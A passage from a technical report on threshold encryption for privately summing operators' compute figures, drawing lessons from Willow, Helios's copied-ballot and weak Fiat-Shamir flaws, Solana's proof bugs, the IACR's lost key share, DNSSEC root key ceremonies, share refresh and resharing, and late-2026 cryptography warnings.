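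Each phone encrypts its data with its own one-time key, then encrypts that key under the committee's joint public key. The server adds up the encrypted data and, separately, the encrypted keys. The decryptors decrypt only the sum of the keys, which can then be used to decrypt the sum of the data. In the tests, each decryptor needed about 124 KB of communication, whether each phone sent a thousand figures or ten million.

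Bell-Clark and colleagues chose a lattice-based scheme. They rejected Paillier because its key is hard to split, and exponential ElGamal because each one-time key consists of thousands of numbers and the committee would have to search for each number's sum. Four operators with one figure each don't need the extra layer of keys, but that layer could help if they had to report very detailed breakdowns.

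Willow requires a majority of the decryptors to be honest. If one drops out, the others send the server their backup shares of the missing decryptor's private key, and the server reconstructs that key. This is less attractive for a committee that meets every quarter, because the server would still have the absent member's key at the next meeting. In ElectionGuard's method, an absence doesn't reveal anyone's key.

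A dishonest server might ask the decryptors to decrypt one phone's message instead of the sum. Willow therefore adds verifiers, who hold no key shares. They check that the ciphertext to be decrypted combines messages from the right number of phones and counts none twice. They can't stop the server from leaving phones out, because nobody knows in advance which phones will report. A system for summing compute figures would not have this problem, since its list of operators is fixed.

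Bell-Clark and colleagues also describe an attack in which a dishonest contributor cancels out other people's reports. Operator D could multiply A's and B's reports together and post the inverse as its own. The total would then be C's figure alone, 9,300. Willow prevents this by requiring each phone to prove that it knows what it has encrypted, and an operator's range proof would serve the same purpose.

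In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found a gap in Willow's security argument. An attacker who has seen other contributors' proofs must still be unable to make a new one without knowing the hidden value, and the original argument did not require this.

Google's newest design makes the contributors key-holders again, but only a few at a time. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google will use it to measure the accuracy of SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. Small committees of phones help decrypt each total, and the server runs inside secure hardware as a second layer of protection. Each phone serves only occasionally, so none has a permanent veto. Because each committee is drawn from millions of phones, the owners are unlikely to know one another, whereas four cloud companies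 holding the key would know whom to approach if they wanted to collude.

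## Helios and its copied ciphertexts, faulty proofs and lost key share

Helios is an open-source voting system that runs in a web browser. Like ElectionGuard, it adds votes encrypted with exponential ElGamal, and its key-holders, called trustees, decrypt only the result. Princeton students have used it to elect a vice president, the Catholic University of Louvain to elect its president, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) to elect its board. Helios has also had problems with copied ciphertexts, faulty proofs and a lost key share, which could affect a compute total even if several parties share the key.

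*Attacking and fixing Helios* (Cortier and Smyth, 2011) describes how a Helios election works. A voter's browser encrypts a 1 for the chosen candidate and a 0 for each of the others, and adds proofs that the ballot is valid. Before casting the ballot, the voter can ask for the random numbers used in the encryption and check it with other software. The browser then won't cast that ballot, because the numbers would let the voter prove to a vote buyer how they voted. An election officer posts the ballots on a bulletin board next to the voters' identities. After the deadline, the officer multiplies the ballots together, and the trustees decrypt the result.

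### Decrypting only a verified total

A quorum of key-holders that can decrypt the total can also decrypt a single report, so each key-holder has to check every ciphertext before using its key share.

In the toy ElGamal system, Operator A's report was (9, 18), and the key-holders opened its product with B's, (8, 9). Suppose a dishonest aggregator (whoever runs the computer that multiplies the reports) sends the key-holders (18, 4) instead. That pair appears nowhere on the bulletin board, because the aggregator made it by multiplying A's report by (2, 13), an encryption of 0 that anyone can produce from the public key. Decryption gives a mask of 6, and 4 divided by 6 is 16, or 2^4, so the key-holders have published A's figure, 4.

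A key-holder who only checked that the ciphertext wasn't one of the four reports would miss this. Checking the decrypted result doesn't help either, because the aggregator can first multiply D's report by its own encryption of 70,000. The product decrypts to 72,400, which looks like an ordinary total for the industry, and the aggregator subtracts 70,000 to get D's 2,400.

The aggregator could also get two reports from a single decryption. It could raise D's report to the power 131,072 and multiply it by C's, which gives an encryption of 131,072 × 2,400 + 9,300 = 314,582,100. That is small enough for the baby-step giant-step search to find. Dividing it by 131,072 gives D's 2,400 as the quotient and C's 9,300 as the remainder. With Paillier, a single decryption could reveal all four reports.

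With a 2-of-3 key, this takes two careless key-holders, or one if the aggregator holds a share. In the running example, the regulator both multiplies the reports and holds a share. If an auditor applied its share to whatever the regulator sent, the regulator could learn every operator's figure despite the split key.

Each key-holder should therefore start from the signed reports and check four things before it produces a partial decryption:

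1. The board has exactly one report from every operator on the agreed list, signed by that operator for that quarter.
2. Every report's proofs are valid, and no ciphertext appears twice.
3. The product, which the key-holder computes itself, equals the ciphertext it is about to decrypt.
4. It has not already helped to decrypt a different total for the same quarter.

The product takes only three multiplications of pairs, so there is no reason to accept one that somebody else computed. The safest arrangement is probably a device that takes in the list of reports and has no command for decrypting a ciphertext supplied from outside.

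Without the signatures, the aggregator could post encryptions of 0 in the names of A, B and C. The product would still be correct, but decrypting it would reveal D's figure.

The fourth check stops anyone from finding D's figure by subtracting one total from another, for instance when D reports late. Similarly, if B revises its report from 18,750 to 19,750 and the key-holders open the total again, everyone learns the size of the revision. B would do better to carry the missing 1,000 units into its next report.

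### Copying someone else's report

Even a correctly computed total can reveal individual reports if one of them is a copy. Cortier and Smyth found that a Helios voter could copy another voter's encrypted ballot and its proofs from the bulletin board and cast it as their own. In their simplest example, the voters are Alice, Bob and Mallory, and Mallory copies Alice's ballot without being able to read it. The candidate Alice chose then has at least two of the three votes, so the result reveals her choice and Bob's.

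In a larger election, each copy shifts the result less, so the attacker needs more of them. Cortier and Smyth roughly estimated how many for French legislative elections, in which each polling station announces its own count. In Aulnay-sous-Bois, where they expected about 291 of a station's 832 voters to turn out, 19 copies would raise a medium-sized party's count by half. That jump would suggest that the targeted voter supported the party. Rural stations are much easier targets. The two smallest in the district of Toul had 8 and 16 registered voters.

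Four operators would make a very small electorate, but their figures can take many more values than a vote, so B can't work out D's figure exactly by copying D's report. It can, however, improve a guess. The copy makes the total 41,200 + 2,400 + 9,300 + 2,400 = 55,300, which B knows is A's and C's figures plus twice D's. Suppose B has studied its rivals' chip purchases and thinks that A and C used 51,500 units between them, which is 1,000 too high. With honest reports, B would subtract that guess and its own 18,750 from the total of 71,650 and estimate D's figure at 1,400, an error of 1,000. With the copy, it gets (55,300 − 51,500) / 2 = 1,900, an error of 500. If a second operator worked with B and also copied D's report, an error of 1,000 in their guess about the remaining operator would put their estimate of D's figure off by only about 333.

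If the key-holders were willing to open corrected totals, B wouldn't need to guess. It could announce that its first report was wrong, file its true figure of 18,750 and wait for the new total of 71,650. The total would have risen by 16,350, which is B's figure minus D's, so B could work out that D's figure is 2,400.

B's signature doesn't prevent this, since it shows only who posted the report, not who made it. Range proofs alone don't prevent it either, because B can copy D's range proof along with D's ciphertext, and the proof is still valid. Range proofs would stop the attack on Willow, in which one contributor cancels out others' reports.

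Cortier and Smyth also showed how to disguise a copied ballot. Exponents wrap around at q, so adding q to some of the numbers in a proof changes the digits without changing what the proof shows. A voter could also rearrange another voter's ciphertexts so that each one counted for a different candidate. If two elections used the same key and the same number of candidates, a voter could copy a ballot from the earlier one. A compute system that kept one joint public key for several years would have many old reports that could be copied.

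They proposed two repairs. In the first, the election officer requires every number in a proof to be between 0 and q − 1, and rejects any ballot that contains a ciphertext already on the board. In the second, the voter's identity is included in the hash that produces the proof's challenge, so a copied proof fails under another name. They preferred the first for Helios, partly because software with access to voters' identities could be used to pick out those unlikely to check their ballots and cheat only them. This objection matters little for compute reports, which operators sign openly. Hashing the quarter along with the name also makes proofs copied from earlier quarters fail.

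The toy system shows how the second repair works. A encrypted its 4 with the random number 5, which gave (9, 18). To prove that it knows the 5, and therefore the encrypted 4, A picks a second random number, say 4 again, and computes 2^4 = 16. It then hashes its own name, the quarter, the joint public key, the ciphertext and the 16. If the hash gives a challenge of 2, A's answer is 4 − 2 × 5, which is 5 modulo 11. A checker confirms that 2^5 × 9^2 is 16 modulo 23.

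If B posts the same ciphertext and proof, the checker hashes B's name instead and gets a different challenge, say 5. The proof fails because 2^5 × 9^5 leaves a remainder of 3. B would need the answer 4 − 5 × 5, and at realistic sizes it can't compute that without A's random number. For a real report, the hash for the range proof would include the same names and dates.

Helios was slow to adopt either repair. *Cortier/Smyth Attack*, a replication from Carleton College, read a vote by copying and altering it, and found no sign of the identity check in version 4. *How Efficient are Replay Attacks against Vote* also describes the latest version at the time, which the IACR was using, as unpatched. It suggests that one reason may have been a common belief, which it calls fallacious, that copying matters little in practice. Operators would do well to check that their software contains the repair.

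### Leaving the statement out of the hash

The repair works only if the hash covers everything it should. In Helios it covered too little, as Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012), in *How Not to Prove Yourself*, discovered. Computing a challenge with a hash, as ElectionGuard's guardians do, is called the Fiat–Shamir method. Papers described two versions of the method without clearly separating them:

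- weak: challenge = hash(first-step numbers)
- strong: challenge = hash(statement, first-step numbers)

The statement includes the ciphertext or partial decryption that the proof is about. Helios used the weak version of the Fiat-Shamir transform, which leaves the statement out of the hash that produces the challenge. A cheater could therefore fix the first-step numbers, learn the challenge and then choose what to prove.

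With the weak version, B can disguise a copy of A's report much better. It multiplies the report by (2, 13), the encryption of 0 from before, and gets (18, 4). Only the 16 goes into the hash, so the challenge is still 2. The encryption of 0 used the random number 1, so B subtracts 2 × 1 from A's answer of 5 and posts 3. The checker computes 2^3 × 18^2, gets 16, and accepts the proof that B knows what is in (18, 4), although B doesn't know. A search for repeated challenges would find the copy, but a search for repeated ciphertexts would not.

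A trustee could cheat in a similar way. In the earlier Chaum–Pedersen example, the regulator's correct partial decryption was 3, its first-step numbers were 16 and 2, the challenge was 3 and the answer was 7. Suppose the regulator publishes 16 and 4 instead, and their hash also happens to be 3. Its answer is still 7. The checker will test whether 8^7 × T^3 leaves 4, where T is the partial decryption. The regulator hasn't had to announce T yet, so it solves the equation for T and announces 2. The proof passes, and with the operator's honest partial decryption the total comes out as 0 instead of 6. At full size the total would be a random number too large for the search to find, and nobody could tell which trustee was responsible.

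Bernhard and colleagues describe these attacks and several others:

| Who cheats | What the weak hash allows |
|---|---|
| One voter | A disguised copy of another ballot |
| One voter | A ballot containing a huge random number, so that the search for the total fails |
| One trustee | A false partial decryption that nobody can trace |
| All the trustees and one voter | One ballot containing any number of votes, positive or negative |
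| All the trustees and one voter, if the trustees can also see every voter's random numbers | Any result they like |

The attacks worked on the live version of Helios. Bernhard and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used them, since every known election had produced a result and the IACR's 2010 bulletin board contained no copied ballots. They also could not see how to cast more than one false ballot per election, because the trustees have to choose the private key to fit the hash in that ballot's proof.

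One false report is enough to corrupt a compute total, since it could hide or invent any amount of compute. But choosing the private key requires control of the whole key ceremony, so a single honest key-holder can prevent it. A reluctant operator acting alone is more worrying, because it could make the total unreadable by submitting a report that contains a random number. The 2012 paper's version of this attack can be detected because one of the proof's two challenges is zero, but only if somebody checks for that.

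The remedy is to use the strong version everywhere, which adds a few numbers to the hash and takes almost no extra work. Bernhard and colleagues prove that Helios would then keep ballots secret even if all but one of the trustees were dishonest, provided it also rejected repeated ciphertexts.

### The same mistake in Solana

Thirteen years later, researchers found two flaws of this kind in the Solana blockchain. Its confidential transfers encrypt balances and payments with a variant of ElGamal, so the network can subtract a payment from one balance and add it to another without reading the amounts. A program checks zero-knowledge proofs that, for instance, the sender's remaining balance isn't negative.

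A researcher known as LonelySloth reported the first flaw on 16 April 2025. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on that flaw, the program left some parts of the proof out of the hash. An attacker could have forged proofs to create unlimited tokens or withdraw tokens from any account. While distributing the patch the next day, engineers found a similar problem elsewhere in the code that needed a second patch. By the evening of 18 April, validators holding a large majority of the stake were running patched software.

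On 10 June, a researcher from the security company zkSecurity reported the second flaw. The company's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* traces it to the proof for transfer fees. The fee is either a percentage of the payment or a fixed maximum, and the sender has to prove that it is one of the two without revealing which. As in ElectionGuard's proof that a vote is 0 or 1, the sender fakes one half of the proof and chooses that half's challenge.

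Solana's program checked several equations at once by multiplying them by powers of a random weight and adding them up. The weight came from another hash, which left out a challenge chosen by the sender. A dishonest sender could learn the weight before choosing the challenge, and then choose it so that the errors canceled. If the weight is 5, errors of 5 and −1 in two equations add up to 5 + 5 × (−1) = 0, and the combined check passes although both equations are false. The sender could have avoided the fee, or created or destroyed tokens by encrypting a false fee. The fix took one line of code, which added the challenge to the hash.

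This time Solana's engineers did more than issue a patch. They turned off confidential transfers on 11 June and the whole proof program on 19 June until auditors could examine it, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the June flaw. Hardly anyone was using confidential transfers yet, and the foundation knows of no attack that exploited either flaw. Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025) reports that one follow-up audit, from 21 August to 23 September, found no problems of high or medium severity.

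An audit had also preceded the first flaw, so a clean audit offers only modest reassurance. Good tools did not prevent the omissions either. In an audit of the same code, zkSecurity notes that the code builds its hashes with Merlin, a library made for the purpose, but programmers still have to pass Merlin every value. OtterSec (2026) describes a similar ordering mistake in other proof software, which let OtterSec's researchers "prove" that they had a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

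A forged proof would be harder to detect in a compute reporting system than on Solana. zkSecurity points out that an attack on the fees would have been detectable because the recipient and a designated authority can decrypt the amounts. Nobody is supposed to decrypt an individual compute report, so an operator with a forged range proof could lower the total every quarter undetected.

zkSecurity's advice is to "hash everything the prover sends". One way to test for omissions is to have two teams write the software separately from the same complete specification. If one program leaves a value out of the hash, the two will compute different challenges and reject each other's honest proofs.

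### The cryptographers who lost a key share

In 2025 the IACR, whose members include many leading cryptographers, could not read the result of its election. Turner (2025) reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that voting for three directors and four officers ran from 17 October to 16 November. The three members of the election committee were the trustees, and all three had to take part in decryption.

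In a statement on 21 November, the association said that requiring all three trustees to take part in decryption ensured that no two could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes (IACR, 2025). But one trustee, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had uploaded their partial decryptions, and the public election page showed whose was missing. Those two were not enough to recover the result, because each trustee had chosen a private key independently and nobody held a backup share of anyone else's.

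The association voided the election and opened a new one the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Voting ran until 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla, whom IACR (2024) lists as president for 2023 to 2025. The association also promised trustees a written procedure for before and during elections, and said it would adopt a 2-of-3 rule for the keys.

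The statement does not say whether the new rule already applied to the rerun. In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Bernhard, a voting-systems specialist, and the hosts discussed Helios's lack of support for 2-of-3 decryption. Modified versions such as *helios server mixnet* did support it. The rerun seems to have produced a result, because IACR's list of board members now shows Allison Bishop, previously the vice president, as president for 2026 to 2028.

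Under the 2-of-3 rule, any two trustees can now read any ballot, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) suggested 3-of-5 instead. That would stop two colluding trustees and survive the loss of two shares, but the association would need two more people who can look after a key. Another commenter quotes Ben Adida, who created Helios, as telling the *New York Times* that managing secret keys is the hardest part, even for the world's best cryptographers.

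The IACR lost about a month, and its members had to vote again. An operator might welcome such a delay. Under a 3-of-3 rule, if key-holders post their partial decryptions one after another, the last can work out the total before anyone else does. An operator who was last and disliked the total could claim to have lost its share, and nobody could prove otherwise. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two would already have published enough to reveal the total.

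With 2-of-3, however, a lost share can go unnoticed for years if the same two key-holders always decrypt, and losing a second share then makes the total unreadable. All three should therefore post a partial decryption every quarter, even though two are enough.

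## Ceremonies and key changes at the DNSSEC root and in drand

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to stop anyone forging the answers, and the root key signs the top of the system. Losing that key would cause trouble across the internet, whereas the IACR's lost key share spoiled one election, so the people who run the DNSSEC root have spent 16 years working out how to look after a key and change it.

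Three kinds of change can happen to a shared key:

- **Share refresh** replaces all the key shares but keeps the same key and the same key-holders.
- **Resharing** moves the same key to a new set of key-holders or a new quorum rule.
- **Key replacement** retires the public key and generates a new one.

The DNSSEC root has gone through key replacement twice. drand, a public source of random numbers, has used resharing to change its members.

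### How a root ceremony works

About four times a year, the root key signs the short-term keys that Verisign, a domain-name company, uses to sign the root zone for the next three months. The rest of the time, the root key stays offline in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it. IANA, the part of the nonprofit ICANN that manages the root, keeps HSMs at one site in California and one in Virginia.

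IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among people who each control one piece:

| Role | What they control | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The script, and a guard key needed for every deposit box | At least 2 per site |
| Internal witness | A check on the administrator, and the record of what happened | At least 2 per site |
| First safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the modules | 2 per site |
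| Second safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 2 per site |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box, which contains a smart card | 7 per site |
| Recovery key share holder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | 7 in total |

The crypto officers and recovery share holders are volunteers from the technical community with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. A signing ceremony goes roughly as follows:

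1. The two controllers open their safes. Three crypto officers open their deposit boxes together with the administrator and take out their smart cards, which are in sealed bags.
2. The officers' cards go into the module one at a time, which activates it.
3. The staff check that the signing request really came from Verisign, either by tracing it to the previous request or by having a Verisign representative read out its hash.
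4. The module signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter.
5. The staff deactivate the module and seal everything in numbered bags. Nobody leaves until the bags are back in the safes.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it, so security depends on who can get at the cards.

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* puts the minimum attendance at about a dozen people, including an outside auditor, and members of the public can apply to watch. Those who can't attend can check the record afterwards. For a February 2025 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* provides the planned script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, the equipment logs and the signing computer's entire operating system.

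Small departures from the script are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the April 2025 ceremony as the first in two years without any. Even so, IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key with no exceptions. The operators of a compute system should expect similar departures and assign someone to record them.

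A system for summing compute figures should not copy the way the DNSSEC root stores its key. Three officers' cards unlock a hardware security module that contains the whole key, so someone who broke the module's protections would not need the officers. In ElectionGuard's ceremony, no device ever contains the whole key.

### Backup shares and bad days

The modules' backups are encrypted under a storage master key. Seven volunteers each keep a share of that key on a smart card, usually in a bank deposit box, and any five can rebuild it. The volunteers must prove each year that they still have their shares. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA also asks them to travel to a ceremony every five years so staff can test or update the card. A similar yearly check might have revealed the IACR's missing key before anyone voted.

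If three of the seven shares were lost, the remaining four could not rebuild the master key. But the working modules would still contain it, so IANA could issue new shares. A compute system with a properly split key has no such fallback, so the key can't be recovered once too few shares remain for a quorum.

Two ceremonies in 2020 tested these arrangements. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in California, staff were replacing the old locks on the safes when one would not open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the volunteers, describes how a locksmith spent two days drilling into the safe. Three volunteers, the minimum required, could stay, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February.

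Then the pandemic stopped the volunteers from traveling. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, four of them were to send in their deposit-box keys for the April ceremony, and staff were to act in their place. The Register (2020) reports that the ceremony would cover nine months instead of the usual three, since nobody knew when a normal one could happen.

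That was a reasonable choice for the root, because each signature is valid for at most 21 days and someone had to produce new ones. But it gave four deposit-box keys to the organization that the volunteers were supposed to check, and three cards are enough to activate a module. A compute total would not need such an exception, because encrypted reports do not expire and the key-holders can wait. If the key-holders sent their shares to the regulator instead, the regulator could read every report on the bulletin board, and no later ceremony could undo that.

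### Replacing the root key in 2018 and 2026

It is easy to sign with a new root key but hard to get the public half to every resolver, the servers that look up names for users' devices. A resolver that checks signatures but doesn't have the new key will reject correct answers, and websites and email will stop working for its users.

IANA therefore publishes the new key well in advance, alongside the old one and signed by it. Resolvers with automatic updates start to trust the new key after seeing it there for 30 days. The dates below come from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*:

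| Step | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the new key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
| Start signing with it | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Revoke the old key | 11 January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Remove the old key from the root zone | 22 March 2019 | Due 22 March 2027 |
| Delete the old private key | May and August 2019 | Planned for April 2027 |

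The first switch was scheduled for October 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year. *Root Zone KSK Roll What Happened and Why It Matters* attributes the delay to unexpected data from resolvers, some of which appeared not to have the new key. There was little disruption when the change took place.

The second switch took place on schedule, at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages, but it described an administrator whose mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, had stopped resolving signed domains, so email piled up. Another user had a router whose firmware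 had only the old key.

IANA can postpone or reverse any phase of the key change until it revokes the old key, and at the February 2025 ceremony it prepared signatures for backing out. It had already abandoned one replacement key, generated in April 2023, in favor of one it made a year later for a new model of hardware security module. Nobody had to do anything about the abandoned key because it had never gone into use. The same would be true of a joint public key that the key-holders rejected before any operator had encrypted a report with it.

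Four operators are much easier to update than the world's resolvers. If Operator D used the old key by mistake, multiplying its report by the other three would give a ciphertext that neither key could decrypt. The key-holders would catch the mistake before trying to decrypt, because the hash in D's range proof should include the joint public key, and the proof would fail when they checked it against the new one.

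### Refreshing shares by adding zero

Suppose an attacker breaks into the regulator's systems in March and copies its key share, then does the same to the auditor in October. The attacker never controlled two key-holders at once, but it now has two shares, enough to decrypt under a 2-of-3 rule. Replacing the key every few months would limit the damage, but everyone who encrypts would have to switch to the new key each time. Share refresh prevents this attack without changing the public key.

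*PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) credits the idea to Herzberg and colleagues in 1995. Each key-holder deals out shares of zero, and everyone adds what they receive to their existing share, which changes every share but leaves the secret the same.

In the earlier modulo-97 example, the secret was 42 and the line was 42 + 17x. Its heights gave the regulator 59, the auditor 76 and the operator 93. To refresh, each of them picks a random line that passes through 0 at x = 0. Say the regulator picks 5x, the auditor 30x and the operator 20x:

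| | Regulator | Auditor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 59 | 76 | 93 |
| From the regulator's line | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| From the auditor's line | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| From the operator's line | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| New share, modulo 97 | 17 | 89 | 64 |

The new shares lie on the line 42 + 72x. The regulator and auditor can check this by extending the line back to x = 0, as before: 2 × 17 − 89 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97.

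The shares the attacker collected are now useless. Combining the 59 from March with the 89 from October gives 2 × 59 − 89 = 29, which is not the secret. The attacker can only guess, because for every possible secret there is an old line through the 59 and a new line through the 89.

A dishonest participant could try to change the key during the refresh. If the auditor dealt from 3 + 30x, the new shares would belong to the secret 45, and nobody could use them to decrypt reports encrypted with the existing public key. Commitments like those in ElectionGuard's ceremony prevent this because they let the others check that each line starts at 0.

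An intruder who is still inside the regulator's systems during the refresh learns the new share as well as the old one, so it makes sense to rebuild or replace the machines first.

Share holders must also destroy their old shares. If 59 and 76 both survive on backup tapes, anyone who finds them can compute the secret, 2 × 59 − 76 = 42, however many refreshes have happened since. The IACR's experience is a reason to keep a spare copy of each share, but holders must find, destroy and replace every spare at each refresh, so a system that refreshes monthly probably can't keep its spares in bank vaults.

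*PIVOT* combines these steps in a current design. Its servers apply a secret key to a client's input without seeing the input, using mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. This is a different task from summing encrypted figures, but the design splits the key with Shamir's secret sharing, and its refresh would work for exponential ElGamal too. The servers create the key without a dealer, as in ElectionGuard. At each refresh, they first agree on a certificate for the new set of shares, then switch to that set together and erase the old shares.

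The certificate prevents accidental mixing of old and new shares. If the regulator used its new share, 17, while the auditor still used its old one, 76, they would decrypt with 2 × 17 − 76, or 55, and get nonsense. In *PIVOT*, every request names one certificate, and each server must prove that it used a matching share.

### Resharing with a new committee

Refreshing keeps the same three key-holders. Suppose they now want to add a university and a second operator and move to a 3-of-5 rule. Any quorum under the old rule can make the change, so the regulator and auditor can do it even if the original operator refuses.

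Sharma and Srivastava's method starts from the Lagrange weights that the old quorum would use for decryption. For positions 1 and 2 these are 2 and −1. The regulator's weighted share is 2 × 17 = 34 and the auditor's is −89, which is 8 modulo 97. These add up to 42, but the two never put them together. Each instead splits its own number among the five new key-holders, using a parabola because the new quorum is three. If the regulator picks 34 + 11x + 6x² and the auditor picks 8 + 20x + 3x², the five receive:

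| New key-holder | From the regulator | From the auditor | New share, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 51 | 31 | 82 |
| Auditor | 80 | 60 | 43 |
| First operator | 24 | 95 | 22 |
| University | 77 | 39 | 19 |
| Second operator | 45 | 86 | 34 |

The new shares lie on the polynomial 42 + 31x + 9x². The weights for positions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, −3 and 1, so the shares combine to 3 × 82 − 3 × 43 + 22 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. The public key stays the same, and the operators don't need to know that the key-holders have changed.

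Someone has to check that the regulator split up 34. In an ElGamal system, anyone can compute g^17 from the published commitments, square it, and compare the result with the regulator's commitment to its new constant. *PIVOT* needs a more elaborate proof because its commitments and its public key use different kinds of mathematics.

The same procedure can replace a lost share. If the operator had lost its share, 64, the regulator and auditor could reshare to the same three parties under the same 2-of-3 rule, and the operator would get a working share again. The IACR's trustees couldn't have done this, since their rule required all three shares.

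drand depends on resharing. It publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals, for uses such as lotteries and blockchains. Its members, known as the League of Entropy, include companies and universities, and Cloudflare and several partners launched the group in 2019. Each member holds a share of one signing key. For every round, a quorum's partial signatures combine into a single signature, and its hash is the random number. Programs all over the internet have the public key built in, so replacing it whenever a member joined or left would be a nuisance. The members reshare the key instead, and the programs go on checking the numbers as before.

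Old shares still work after resharing. In the toy example, 17, 89 and 64 still lie on a line that leads to 42, and any two of them are enough to find it. If the auditor forgets to erase its 89 and the operator keeps its 64, those two can decrypt without the rest of the new committee, even though the new rule requires three of five members. They compute 3 × 89 − 2 × 64 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. In drand, a quorum of former members who had kept their shares could work out future random numbers early.

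Resharing is a good way to deal with an audit firm whose contract has ended if most of the old key-holders can be trusted to erase their shares, since nobody can prove that they have deleted a number. If the key-holders suspect that a quorum of old shares has survived, they need a new key.

### Why Paillier shares get longer

In the toy example, the arithmetic wraps around at 97, so every share stays below that no matter how often the key-holders refresh or reshare. The shares in threshold Paillier without a dealer are ordinary whole numbers, so they have no such limit.

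Without wrapping, the refresh above would have turned 59, 76 and 93 into 114, 186 and 258. Refreshing this way isn't much of a problem, because adding numbers of similar size makes the total only slightly longer. Resharing is worse, because each key-holder has to hide its share behind much larger random numbers, and the results become the new shares. The next resharing then has to hide those shares behind even larger numbers.

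With a safety margin of 128 bits, ten resharings would add at least 1,280 bits, or 160 bytes, to each key share. Friedman and colleagues' shares for ten participants started at 537 bytes, so their size and the work of a partial decryption would both grow by about 30%. The factor Δ in Paillier's Lagrange weights adds a little more with each resharing. This growth would be manageable for decades if the committee changed once a year, but not if it changed every hour.

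### What happens to a retired key

IANA keeps an old root key for 30 days after it stops signing, then has to destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. The policy forbids archiving it. A surviving copy would do little harm once the public key had been revoked and resolvers had stopped trusting it, because they would reject anything signed with the old key.

A decryption key is different because retiring it doesn't protect the reports already encrypted with it. Operators can stop using a joint public key, but their earlier reports are on a public bulletin board, and anyone may have saved a copy. A quorum that keeps its shares can decrypt those reports ten years later, and neither an announcement nor a new key can revoke that ability.

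The same difference applies to theft. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* calls for replacing a stolen root key, which prevents the thief from forging new answers once resolvers stop trusting the old key. Replacing a decryption key after someone steals a quorum of its shares protects only future reports.

Replacing the key limits how many compute reports one key can open, which share refresh and resharing can't do. If the key-holders kept one key for five years, a thief with a quorum's shares could read 20 quarters of reports from each operator. If they replaced the key every quarter, the thief could read only one quarter of reports from each.

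The key-holders also have no good reason to keep an old key once they have published a total. An auditor can recheck the total years later without any key share, using the reports, partial decryptions and proofs that stay on the bulletin board.

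## The December 2026 cryptography warnings and lattice-based alternatives

Splitting the decryption key does not protect against someone who can work out the private key from the joint public key. In the toy ElGamal system, the joint public key was 13, which the table of powers lists as 2^7, so anyone could look up the private key, 7, without stealing a share. This is supposed to be infeasible at realistic sizes, but announcements in November and December 2026 raised doubts about which sizes and schemes are still safe.

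### What the AI companies found

The first finding concerned factoring, whose difficulty protects Paillier encryption. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported on 9 November that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures under 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

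On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST, the US standards agency, chose these encryption and signature standards to withstand quantum computers. One paper gives a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice these standards use, and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the results.

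Two days later, in a warning on a different subject, the White House cyber office and two security agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (*Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, NSA (2026) urged the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

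In the newest statement, from 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that their researchers separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

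### What officials said and what experts infer

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organizations should aggressively accelerate their transition. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older algorithms. None of these statements names the weakened algorithms.

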